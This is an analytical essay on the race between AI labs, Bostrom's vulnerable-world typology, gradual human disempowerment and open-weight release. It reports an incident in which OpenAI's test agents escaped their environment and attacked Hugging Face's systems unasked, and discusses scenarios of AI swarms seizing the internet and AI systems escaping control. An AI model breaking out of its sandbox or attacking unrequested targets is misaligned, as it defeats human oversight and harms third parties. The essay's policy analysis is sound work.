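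That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin estimates that the monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing. If so, the same machines do about 17 per cent less work, and a lab that adopts the monitoring alone gives an advantage to any lab that does not.

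Axios also quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The article appeared on 9 September, six days after OpenAI released Astra. A few days earlier, the New York State Assembly (2026) had published a letter from the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws, calling on the labs to agree on a pacing framework immediately.

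In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

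He proposed three steps:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying it.

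Anthropic committed to the first step, accepting inspection, whatever its rivals did. The commitment did not require the company to slow down.

Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other leaders answered the same day. Elon Musk, who heads the rival lab SpaceXAI, wrote about an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace frontier development, and said in an interview released that day that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished.

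### David Sacks's dare

David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied that OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down voluntarily. Berkowitz quotes him as saying that if they did not, people would know the proposal was either a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, or an election-season trick. Fudenberg and Koh mention other critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. Limiting the pace of development benefits a company that is already ahead. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

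The labs faced real obstacles to agreeing to slow down. One is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead lists limits on output among the forms of cooperation that could raise antitrust concerns, and argues that even the possibility of legal action may deter labs from cooperating on safety. He wants legislators or regulators to say clearly which kinds of cooperation are lawful. Another obstacle is that a lab can hide what it has built internally, so its rivals would find it hard to trust a promise to slow down.

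However, antitrust law does not stop a lab from slowing down on its own. If a lab keeps going, its conduct fits both the structural explanation, that it would lose ground by stopping, and Sacks's, that it never meant to stop. Better evidence would come from choices that hurt a lab even if its rivals do nothing. OpenAI's partial pause is one, although an embarrassing security failure prompted it. The rules a lab supports are also evidence. A cap on the most capable model anyone may train would hurt the leader most, while an expensive licence would mostly keep out newcomers.

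Axios called the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab would race even if it knew that the others would slow down. Information about rivals would not change that without penalties for breaking an agreement to slow down. If the leaders mean what they wrote on 12 September, the problem is milder, because each would slow down if the others did. Trustworthy information about rivals might then be enough to get them all to slow down.

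### Castle Bravissimo and the leader's choice

In note 29 of his 2019 paper, Bostrom classes such a race as a Type-2a vulnerability. In unfavourable circumstances, he writes, a leading developer of superintelligence might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a developer willing to take greater risks.

The note belongs to a thought experiment he calls "Castle Bravissimo", after Castle Bravo, an early thermonuclear bomb that American scientists tested in 1954. They expected a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most, because they assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. The other kind contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned the inhabitants of islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

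Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the scientists got this calculation wrong and not the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. In his hypothetical scenario Castle Bravissimo, the atmosphere can ignite, the physicists overlook this as easily as they overlooked the lithium, and the first test in 1945 ends life on Earth. This version is mostly about a mistake. It becomes a Type-2a case if the physicists know of a 1 per cent risk and go ahead because they fear a German bomb.

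An AI lab may accept a risk it has estimated at 1 per cent, but that estimate may contain an error like the one about lithium. Competition leaves the lab less time to find the error.

The leader's choice in note 29 depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the leader's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if launched now but would be safe in a year, while a bolder rival's system has a 20 per cent chance. If the leader waits, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent multiplied by the chance that the rival launches during the year. Waiting is therefore safer for the world unless that chance is above one half. A leader who cared only about safety would launch only if it thought the chance was that high, while one who also wanted the prize would launch at a lower chance.

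One such launch would not make devastation extremely likely, which the vulnerable world hypothesis requires, but a long series might. Fifty launches with an independent 5 per cent risk each would carry a total risk of about 92 per cent. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the comparison with rolling dice that have a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Later launches may be much safer if labs learn from each one, or more dangerous if capabilities grow faster than the labs learn. The race can therefore have the incentives of a Type-2a vulnerability without being dangerous enough to confirm the hypothesis.

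Labs also differ from the nuclear powers in Bostrom's main example because they have a government above them. OpenAI and Anthropic operate under American law, so Congress could bind them without any new form of world government. The stronger global governance Bostrom discusses becomes relevant only where the race crosses borders.

Amodei's reasoning implies that this happens fairly soon. He hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. But in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he says that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. If that lead were eight months, American labs could work at half speed for sixteen months before Chinese labs at full speed caught up, a gain of eight months. Gaining two years would require a two-year lead or an agreement with China.

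### Whether the race could be Type-2b

The labs fit Type-2b poorly, because that type involves a great many actors who each do slight damage. There are only a handful of labs, and each could do great harm without help from the others. They can also take a common position far more easily than the drivers of a billion cars. The heads of four leading labs could endorse the same idea within nine hours on a Saturday.

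Type-2b describes the people around the labs better. A customer who pays for a subscription, an investor who buys a few shares or an engineer who takes a job adds almost nothing to the pace of the race, though together they fund and staff it. The labs decide when to train the next model, so a government can limit them directly, much as it can tax fuel at the refinery instead of following every driver.

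The Type-2b reading would be more convincing if thousands of groups could afford to train a dangerous model. An agreement among a few chief executives would then achieve little. The few groups among so many that wanted to cause destruction would also matter more, making the danger more like Type-1.

### Why the race began when it did, and why in AI

In 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race to build powerful AI. They explained why developers might race but not when they would start, and the labs were racing well before anyone had a superintelligence. The vulnerable world hypothesis does not help much in predicting the start either, because Bostrom defines a vulnerability by the level of technology that people have reached.

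A structural explanation starts from how much a little extra speed improves a company's chance of winning. Speed helps little when one company is far ahead or nobody knows whether there is anything to win, but it can help a great deal when several companies are level and the prize is in sight. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed that a general-purpose model could attract a huge number of users, and several other companies had the skill and money to follow.

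The commercial race was therefore under way while the models still seemed fairly harmless. Amodei writes that the 2023 proposals to pause made little sense, because studying alignment in such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By the time he thought a delay would be useful, the labs had investors and staff who expected them to grow. Felstead mentions valuations of many billions of dollars and ever-growing pay packages. If the danger had become obvious before the profits, fewer people would have had something to lose from a slowdown.

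The automation of AI research may now be strengthening the incentive to race, because a small lead can grow instead of disappearing if a better model helps its owner build the next one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account allows for a change in technology to alter the structure in this way.

Most risky technologies do not produce such a race. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but companies have not competed to clone people. Cloning a person would bring little profit or military advantage, many countries forbid it, and a company would lose almost nothing by being second. Whoever leads in AI can expect large returns, and the competition mechanism Dafoe described for military technology gives governments a reason to support their own labs.

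Competition can reward safety when a company's own customers bear the danger, as when an airline that crashes its planes loses passengers. A customer choosing between two AI models has no such reason to pay extra for the one less likely to cause a global catastrophe, because the catastrophe would reach the customers of both. This risk externality makes ordinary competition a danger to everyone else.

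On this question the two accounts mostly agree, since a Type-2a vulnerability is itself defined by incentives. The structural perspective is more useful for comparing technologies before anyone has finished developing them. The vulnerable world hypothesis gives no reason to expect that the black ball in Bostrom's urn, if there is one, will be AI rather than a pathogen.

### Why people who fear the outcome take part

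Amodei writes that the question of whether to work in AI at all haunted him before he helped found Anthropic. He concluded that the danger depends on how people build AI as well as whether they do. In his view, if others will build it anyway, a careful company can develop safety methods that its rivals adopt, and can use the competition for staff and customers to make those rivals more careful. He calls this a "race to the top".

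For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but it is his own account and it supports his own strategy. The method also works only for practices that recruits can see and care about.

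The familiar argument "if I don't develop it, somebody else will" is weaker than Amodei's. Bostrom objects in another note that a developer's work nearly always affects when a discovery arrives. If it didn't, the work would be a waste of time and the developer should stop for that reason. Even a one-month difference can matter if the technology remains dangerous until somebody builds a defence.

This objection also applies to Amodei's argument. If Anthropic is influential enough to raise its rivals' standards, it is probably influential enough to make them hurry. Amodei concedes this, writing that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Whether Anthropic has reduced the total danger depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

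Note 29 makes participation look like a response to a bolder rival. A structural analyst would add that people who worry about AI and think nobody should build it have mostly gone elsewhere, so the worried people who work at the labs are those who found a reason to take part. That reason may be sound, but its popularity inside the labs is poor evidence for it.

People can also keep acting on a reason after the facts behind it have changed. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project justified their work by the danger of a Nazi bomb, and Bostrom notes that they carried on after Germany's defeat. A lab that races because it fears a careless competitor should be able to say what news about that competitor would make it stop.

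### If one lab or its staff walked away

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer the deep learning behind today's models, called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. Whether their leaving would slow the race depends partly on how easily the labs could replace them and how many labs lost staff.

Suppose 50 of a lab's 1,000 researchers resign and its progress slows by 5 per cent, so that it loses about two and a half weeks over a year. If the next lab was only one week behind, it takes the lead, and the world's most advanced model arrives one week late. If every lab lost the same share of its researchers, the delay would be the full two and a half weeks. Departures from a single lab can never delay the frontier by more than that lab's lead, which is the simplest form of the structural argument about replaceable actors.

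Some safety-minded staff, though, do the work that makes models less dangerous, or object when a manager wants to skip a test. If they leave and the race goes on, the models may arrive almost as soon and be less safe. But resignations can also alarm the public and legislators, who can impose limits on all the labs at once. Staff may have more influence while they can still threaten to leave. If Amodei is right that labs copy practices to attract recruits, a credible threat by several hundred people could win concessions that a quiet departure would not.

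In the one precedent, Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because of disagreements about safety. OpenAI kept racing after they left, and it gained a strong competitor. Bengio, by contrast, wants people to leave frontier companies altogether. Still, the precedent counts against the belief that a lab will slow down once its most worried employees have gone.

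Replacing a chief executive might not do much more. A successor would face the same investors, rivals and customers, and the heads of four leading labs already agree publicly that development should be slower. Still, because there are so few labs, individuals matter more than they would on a crowded avalanche slope. Even in Gan's model, one lab's restraint yields roughly a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. Individuals matter most when they use their position to secure a rule that also binds the other labs.

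### How talk of a race can help to start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh offer a third explanation in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argue that describing AI development as a race is itself dangerous, because it can encourage developers and governments to neglect safety and can help start a real race. They wrote when governments were beginning to announce national ambitions in AI, and they asked researchers to promote other ways of describing its development.

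For example, the leader waits if they put the chance of a rival's launch at 40 per cent, but launches if they put it at 60. A few speeches about a ruthless competitor could raise that estimate from 40 to 60 per cent, even if the technology and the prize stayed the same. The launch would then give the competitor a reason to hurry, which would make the speeches seem right.

The Manhattan Project is a historical warning that a country can race against an opponent that is barely competing. Fear of a German bomb drove the project, but Bostrom cites the account of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, which suggests that Hitler had limited enthusiasm for the bomb and that talk of a runaway chain reaction may have reduced it further. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) makes a similar argument about the present in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, questioning whether China is in a race with the United States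 to build superintelligence.

If he is right, Amodei's limit on how far democracies can slow down may be too strict, because it assumes that Chinese projects would continue at full speed and pull ahead. Berkowitz reports that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart in September 2026, but the lack of a public appeal doesn't show how fast Chinese labs are trying to go or what they would accept in a negotiation. American officials could learn more by asking, and by offering terms that each side could verify.

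Public statements can also make restraint more likely. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that each lab knows the others see the problem, and knows that the others know it sees the problem too. Two labs that both want to slow down may need this knowledge before either does so.

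Rhetoric cannot fully explain the race, because a lab that falls behind loses customers whatever journalists call the contest. The leaders' declarations in September 2026 also provided a rough test. If the labs had been racing only because each misjudged what the others wanted, the declarations should have gone far towards ending the race. Two months later, however, Amodei was proposing laws to impose speed limits. Perhaps the leaders did not believe one another, in which case better evidence about each lab's conduct would help. If they did believe one another, the money was enough to keep them racing.

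### Steamboats, meatpackers and AI labs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that such races need extraordinary remedies. They point out that companies in many industries have competed by neglecting safety, including the operators of American steamboats, meatpacking plants and mines. These companies could leave other people to pay for the damage, and the race to the bottom ended once regulation made the companies bear the cost. Governments can do this through inspections, standards, liability for harm or labels that inform buyers about the product.

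Narayanan and Kapoor's example from AI is self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and General Motors closed Cruise's robotaxi business after serious accidents. They believe poor safety helped cause these failures. The fatal crash in Tempe partly supports their view, since it damaged Uber's programme, but it also happened because Arizona had required so little of Uber beforehand.

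The argument fits the American part of the labs' race well because the risk externality is familiar, the companies are few, and a government already has authority over them. The structural perspective supports the same remedy and does not require the broad powers that Bostrom considers.

It fits less well where the harm could occur during development or be very large. Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned about how companies use AI than about how they develop it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved. Liability is also less effective when the damage could exceed what a company owns, because the company cannot pay the rest. A lab worth $500 billion that risks $5 trillion of damage would bear at most a tenth of the loss. In such cases, a regulator has to set conditions before development goes further, as aviation authorities do before an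 aircraft carries passengers.

Steamboat regulators could wait for boilers to explode and then write better rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to learn in the same way. Amodei thinks the labs may have 6 to 12 months before a failure like the one at Hugging Face could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Ordinary regulation can still work on his timetable, but legislators would have to act after a small incident instead of waiting for a large one.

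## Handing decisions to AI a little at a time

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, but almost anyone can hand a decision to one. A manager lets an AI system choose suppliers, an official lets one draft a regulation, and a teenager asks one for advice instead of asking a friend. Each gains something and does no noticeable harm. In Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability, a great many slightly damaging acts add up to devastation. If handing over decisions like these eventually left people unable to steer their societies, that would fit Type-2b better than the race between AI labs does.

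### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system tries to seize power. Voting, strikes and boycotts give people some deliberate influence over governments and companies. But Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to a less visible influence, which people have because economies, states and cultures have never been able to function without them.

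A café needs people to grow, ship and brew its coffee, and customers who have earned the money to buy it. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. If AI systems did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

Governments also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Suppose taxes on wages supply 80 per cent of a government's revenue. A strike by half the workforce would then cost it 40 per cent of its revenue. If taxes on wages supplied only 10 per cent, the same strike would cost it 5 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government in that second position to states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens. Automated police and soldiers would remove another check on governments,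 because human police and soldiers can refuse orders.

An ideology that ruined its followers has tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote and passed on much of what people read, such an ideology could keep spreading however much harm it did.

People may find it hard to refuse to hand decisions to AI. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, much as a state without modern weapons may lose to one that has them. The companies that gain customers can then spend their money on influencing laws and public opinion. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

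The process might look like success for a long time. In the milder version, people grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so they might not be a clear warning sign.

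Two AI safety researchers had described parts of this process earlier. Paul Christiano argued in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that machine learning would make people better at getting what they can measure, which could cause "a slow-rolling catastrophe". For example, a police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime might succeed by discouraging victims from reporting it.

Andrew Critch put more emphasis on competition. In 2023 he and Stuart Russell described a "production web", in which companies automate to work faster and prefer to trade with other automated companies, which respond just as quickly. Eventually the companies supply one another and have no commercial reason to protect human beings. Critch calls something like this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that leads to the same result whoever takes part. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats this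 as essentially the idea behind the avalanche comparison. Critch's personal judgement in 2024 was that there is a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. An agreement among competitors could slow Critch's production web, but it would help less with Christiano's problem, because even a government with no rivals can pursue the wrong measure.

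### Seven hours a week and 1 per cent of income

Bostrom's income calculation shows how small an incentive might be enough to drive such a process. In it, an act saves each person who does it a fraction X of their income but ruins civilization if half the world does it. Suppose, for simplicity, that 8 billion people each earn £30,000 a year and that the collapse would wipe out all of it. The total loss would be £240 trillion a year, or £60,000 for each of the 4 billion people who caused it. If X is 1 per cent, each of them would have done it to save £300.

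A person who cared about strangers as much as about herself would never accept that bargain. But a person who gives a stranger's loss half a per cent of the weight she gives her own counts the £60,000 as £300, so she is tempted by any saving above £300. If she becomes twice as altruistic, she is tempted only by savings above £600, or 2 per cent of her income. Becoming more altruistic therefore makes a difference only if the act saves her between £300 and £600.

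Bostrom guesses that less than 1 per cent would be enough. He bases this on how little most people give to global charities, but concedes that people may sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do good. He also thinks a modest increase in benevolence could help indirectly by making it easier for a society to establish stronger institutions.

The gains people report from AI are far above 1 per cent. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, or about 17 per cent of a 40-hour week. If the time saved were income, and if using AI were as harmful as the act in Bostrom's example, people would have to be about 17 times as altruistic as in that example to refuse to use AI.

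However, the time saved may not raise the scientists' pay. They put most of it back into research, so the benefit may go to their employers or the public. They also lose some of the gain to checking the AI's work, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves.

A better measure of X would be how much someone loses by not using AI while others use it. Suppose AI lets every grant applicant write twice as many proposals. Nobody's chances improve, but a scientist who stopped using AI would lower hers. The pressure to use AI can therefore remain strong after the original advantage has disappeared.

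The harm from delegating to AI is much more doubtful than the gain. Bostrom stipulates that the act he describes is ruinous. But a scientist who asks an AI model to tidy a paragraph has no reason to think she is helping to end human control of anything, and she may well not be. Nobody has shown that delegation by half the world, or by any other share, would end human control.

This doubt weakens the case for alarm, but it also makes people less likely to hold back. If the person in the example thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the harm is real, she counts the £60,000 as £6,000 and will accept any saving of £30 or more, which is 0.1 per cent of her income.

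### Delegation that leads to more delegation

X stays the same in Bostrom's calculation however many people act. A structural analyst would expect X to change, because each decision to delegate alters the institutions and incentives that shape the next one. Kulveit and colleagues give the example that if companies and students expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in training for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI harder to refuse.

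Suppose organizations differ in how much they must gain before they will delegate decisions to AI, and that this threshold is spread evenly from 0 to 10 per cent of their income. If delegating gains them 2 per cent, a fifth of them do it. Now suppose the gain rises by 0.7 percentage points for every tenth of organizations that delegate. The first fifth raises the gain to 3.4 per cent, so 34 per cent delegate. That raises the gain to about 4.4 per cent, and the process continues until two-thirds delegate, compared with a fifth if the gain had stayed at 2 per cent.

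Without feedback, a charge on delegation worth 1 per cent of income would cut the share from 20 to 10 per cent. With feedback, it would cut the share from 67 to 33 per cent, because each organization that holds back from delegating also reduces the pressure on others to delegate.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the resistance and conflict that new technologies have provoked in the past. If strikes, boycotts and public hostility in the example add 0.4 points to the cost of delegating for every 10 per cent of organizations that delegate, the process stops when about 29 per cent of organizations have done so.

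Resistance could start before AI displaces many people, because people will respond to what they think AI means for them. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe the bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Early resistance is only partly reassuring, because he argues that the most consequential disruptions may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself.

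His criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice the process and stop it. They answer that delegation weakens people's ability to resist. Workers who are easy to replace gain little by striking, and a government with automated surveillance may be able to stop a protest before it starts. If so, resistance would be most effective early on, when people have the least evidence that they need it. The example doesn't show which view is right, because that depends on the sizes of the two feedbacks, and nobody has measured either.

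### How much harm, and how many actors

Bostrom's typology requires analysts to judge how bad the outcome would be. The harsher version of disempowerment, in which people cannot afford food, would clearly qualify as civilizational devastation. In the milder version, nobody dies and world GDP grows, so it would qualify only under Bostrom's allowance for outcomes that are equally bad. That would require judging a permanent loss of influence to be as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity. This is a question of values, and people who are comfortable and well governed might disagree with that judgment.

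Bostrom also mentions a version of his hypothesis that covers only existential catastrophes, which he says include the permanent blighting of humanity's future potential. This version better fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who write that even if nobody's quality of life fell, humanity would lose enormous potential because it could no longer direct resources towards ends it chose.

An analyst would also have to say where the danger begins. Bostrom's figure of half the population is part of his thought experiment. Kulveit and colleagues list the equivalent tipping points for AI among the open research questions.

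The typology also depends on the number of actors, and by that measure the case is not purely Type-2b. Billions of people can decide whether to confide in an AI companion, but very few can decide whether to automate an army. If a thousand governments and large employers made half of the decisions that mattered, regulators could watch only those thousand, but each of them could do serious damage on its own.

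In a note, Bostrom considers a ruler willing to kill much of his own population to keep power. Today this would probably provoke a revolt and wreck the economy, but an AI police force and robot workers could remove both restraints. Bostrom classes this as a special case of Type-2a, in which several regimes together reach the threshold of devastation by harming their own people. He adds that the same technology would give the ruler less reason to kill, because he could stay in power without killing and could support everyone on a small fraction of a much larger national income.

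The note anticipates what Kulveit and colleagues later wrote about states that no longer need their citizens. It also suggests treating automated security forces separately from everyday delegation. A constitutional limit on a few governments could address automated security forces, while everyday delegation needs rules or charges that reach very many people.

### Fragile societies

Other writers look for the vulnerability in society itself. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argue that existential risk research focuses too much on hazards, meaning discrete causes of disaster such as a supervolcano or a nuclear war. They add vulnerability, a weakness that lets a hazard do great harm, and exposure, which brings the hazard and the weakness together. Their "boring apocalypses" arise from slow combinations of social, technical and natural processes,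 many of which would look unimportant individually.

If hospitals relied on an AI system to schedule treatment, for example, a faulty update would be the hazard. The lack of staff who could do the scheduling themselves would be the vulnerability, and the number of hospitals that installed the update would be the exposure. Better testing would reduce the hazard but not the vulnerability or the exposure.

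David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) responds directly to Bostrom. Manheim suggests that as technological societies grow more complex, they may inevitably become so fragile that a combination of failures could bring them down. He presents this as a kind of vulnerable world that could arise without any single destructive invention. In terms of Bostrom's urn, drawing many white balls might be enough.

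Suppose each of twenty services fails on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, two or more will fail on the same day only about once in 5,000 days. If all twenty come to depend on one AI model that also fails on one day in 1,000, they will all fail together once in 1,000 days. Each service is as reliable as before, so its manager has no reason to object.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies similar reasoning to AI. In her scenario, as Jedlička summarizes it, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken a society's resilience and make a collapse more likely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and authority to escape human control once something goes wrong. They expect economic and strategic pressures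 to lead society into this state. Since an ordinary malfunction could then trigger a loss of control, making AI systems pursue the right goals would not remove the danger.

All of these accounts except *Governing Boring Apocalypses* and *The Fragile World Hypothesis* are specifically about AI. They differ over whether there has to be a trigger. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is too uncertain. Disempowerment needs no trigger, and a society could lose control of its institutions while every service ran perfectly. So although frequent large failures would be evidence of fragility, their absence would not show that people were still in charge.

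### What people were delegating in 2026

Scientists are a useful group to study because they use AI more than people in most other occupations. Codreanu and colleagues found this by examining 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists they surveyed used some form of AI every day.

People can use AI often without handing decisions over to it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a task required more expertise. A scientist can also check an answer without telling the model, so the lack of a follow-up message does not prove blind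 trust.

Some of the requests came closer to letting ChatGPT steer the research. According to a summary of the study, OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, 68 per cent of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. They often asked it what to investigate when they were exploring possible directions, but when they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. If many scientists take suggestions from the same few models, those models could influence the direction of a whole field, even though each scientist is free to ignore the suggestions.

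So far, AI also seems to have increased the demand for human judgement. Codreanu and colleagues found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for people to verify AI output. This is evidence against the view that AI simply replaces people, but the backlog also gives people a reason to hand the checking to AI.

Both studies have limits as evidence. Researchers at Google and OpenAI led them, and the OpenAI study covers only people who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics. More importantly, scientists may not resemble companies or governments. Neither study measures any of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues proposed, which are the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount of money these systems spend without supervision, and their role in courts and security forces.

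In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to expect slow change. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

They also see a growing gap between tasks with easily verified answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Most decisions about the direction of a company or country are also open-ended, so on this evidence they should be among the last that anyone has good reason to delegate. But organizations may delegate them before they have good reason to. An AI system that improves a company's quarterly figures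 may win its managers' trust long before it is good at judging what the company should do.

Slow change would give people time to notice a loss of influence and respond. That does not refute *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes a process that could happen without any sudden advance. The pace of change matters less than whether organizations keep people in positions of real authority as they adapt.

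Kapoor and colleagues want to preserve institutions as a source of stability but also to reform them. These aims can conflict, because a reform that removes a delay can also remove a human check. They ask, for example, what stands in the way of testing drugs by computer simulation. If simulations replaced some clinical trials, patients might get good drugs sooner, but doctors and volunteers would be less able to discover that a drug was bad.

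### Accountability after the fact

Bostrom thinks that some Type-2b vulnerabilities do not require mass surveillance. In his climate example, dangerous emissions take time to accumulate, so governments can hold polluters accountable afterwards, and little harm results if a few escape. He does not make this argument about AI.

Delegation probably builds up slowly, as emissions do, but it is harder to observe. An inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney, but a board that approves everything its AI system recommends may look like any other board. A more basic difference is that delegation, unlike emissions, might weaken the institutions that would have to hold people accountable for it. If that happens, a penalty that would have worked early may be impossible to impose later.

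Accountability after the fact works best when a harm has an identifiable victim. An applicant whom an automated system unfairly rejects can sue the employer, and the threat of a lawsuit gives employers a reason to supervise their systems. But nobody can sue over a four-billionth of humanity's lost influence, so governments would need a charge or limit that applies before the damage is done, like the 1 per cent charge in the earlier example.

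Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing the revenue that AI generates, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI systems may own. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. People gain more by evading a limit when it costs them more, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind countries that do not. Bostrom describes the same problem with climate change, where states leave others to cut emissions, and he proposes a global institution that can compel every state to do its part. Such an institution could stop countries from undercutting one another, but if its officials also came to rely on AI systems for their decisions, humans would lose influence at the global level instead.

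Sharing the wealth would not necessarily preserve people's influence either. If a government taxes AI companies and pays its citizens an income, the citizens depend on the government, which no longer depends on their taxes. Owning shares in the companies might not protect citizens for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

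Human oversight also requires that the people approving decisions have the time and experience to judge them. An official who must approve 500 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, and one who has never made such decisions unaided may not recognize a bad one. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, which limits the damage the system can do and how much an organization has to take back if it changes its mind.

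Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. A hospital could build resilience by having its staff schedule treatment without AI one day a month. The staff would keep the skill, and managers would find out whether they could still switch the system off. But these rehearsals would cost money, so hospitals that compete on price would have a reason to drop them unless a regulator required every hospital to hold them.

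## Publishing powerful models openly

A company that has trained a powerful AI model can keep it on its own computers and sell access to it, or publish it for anyone to download. The two accounts can support opposite choices. If the world has a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a few ill-intentioned people could devastate civilization, publishing the model might give those people the means they lack. But an analyst who thinks the main danger is the race between labs might want them to publish everything, because a lab gains no lead from a discovery that its rivals receive at the same time.

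### What a company cannot take back

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. When a company releases them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, study it or train it further. The company no longer sees what people do with it, and if it later discovers a danger, it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded.

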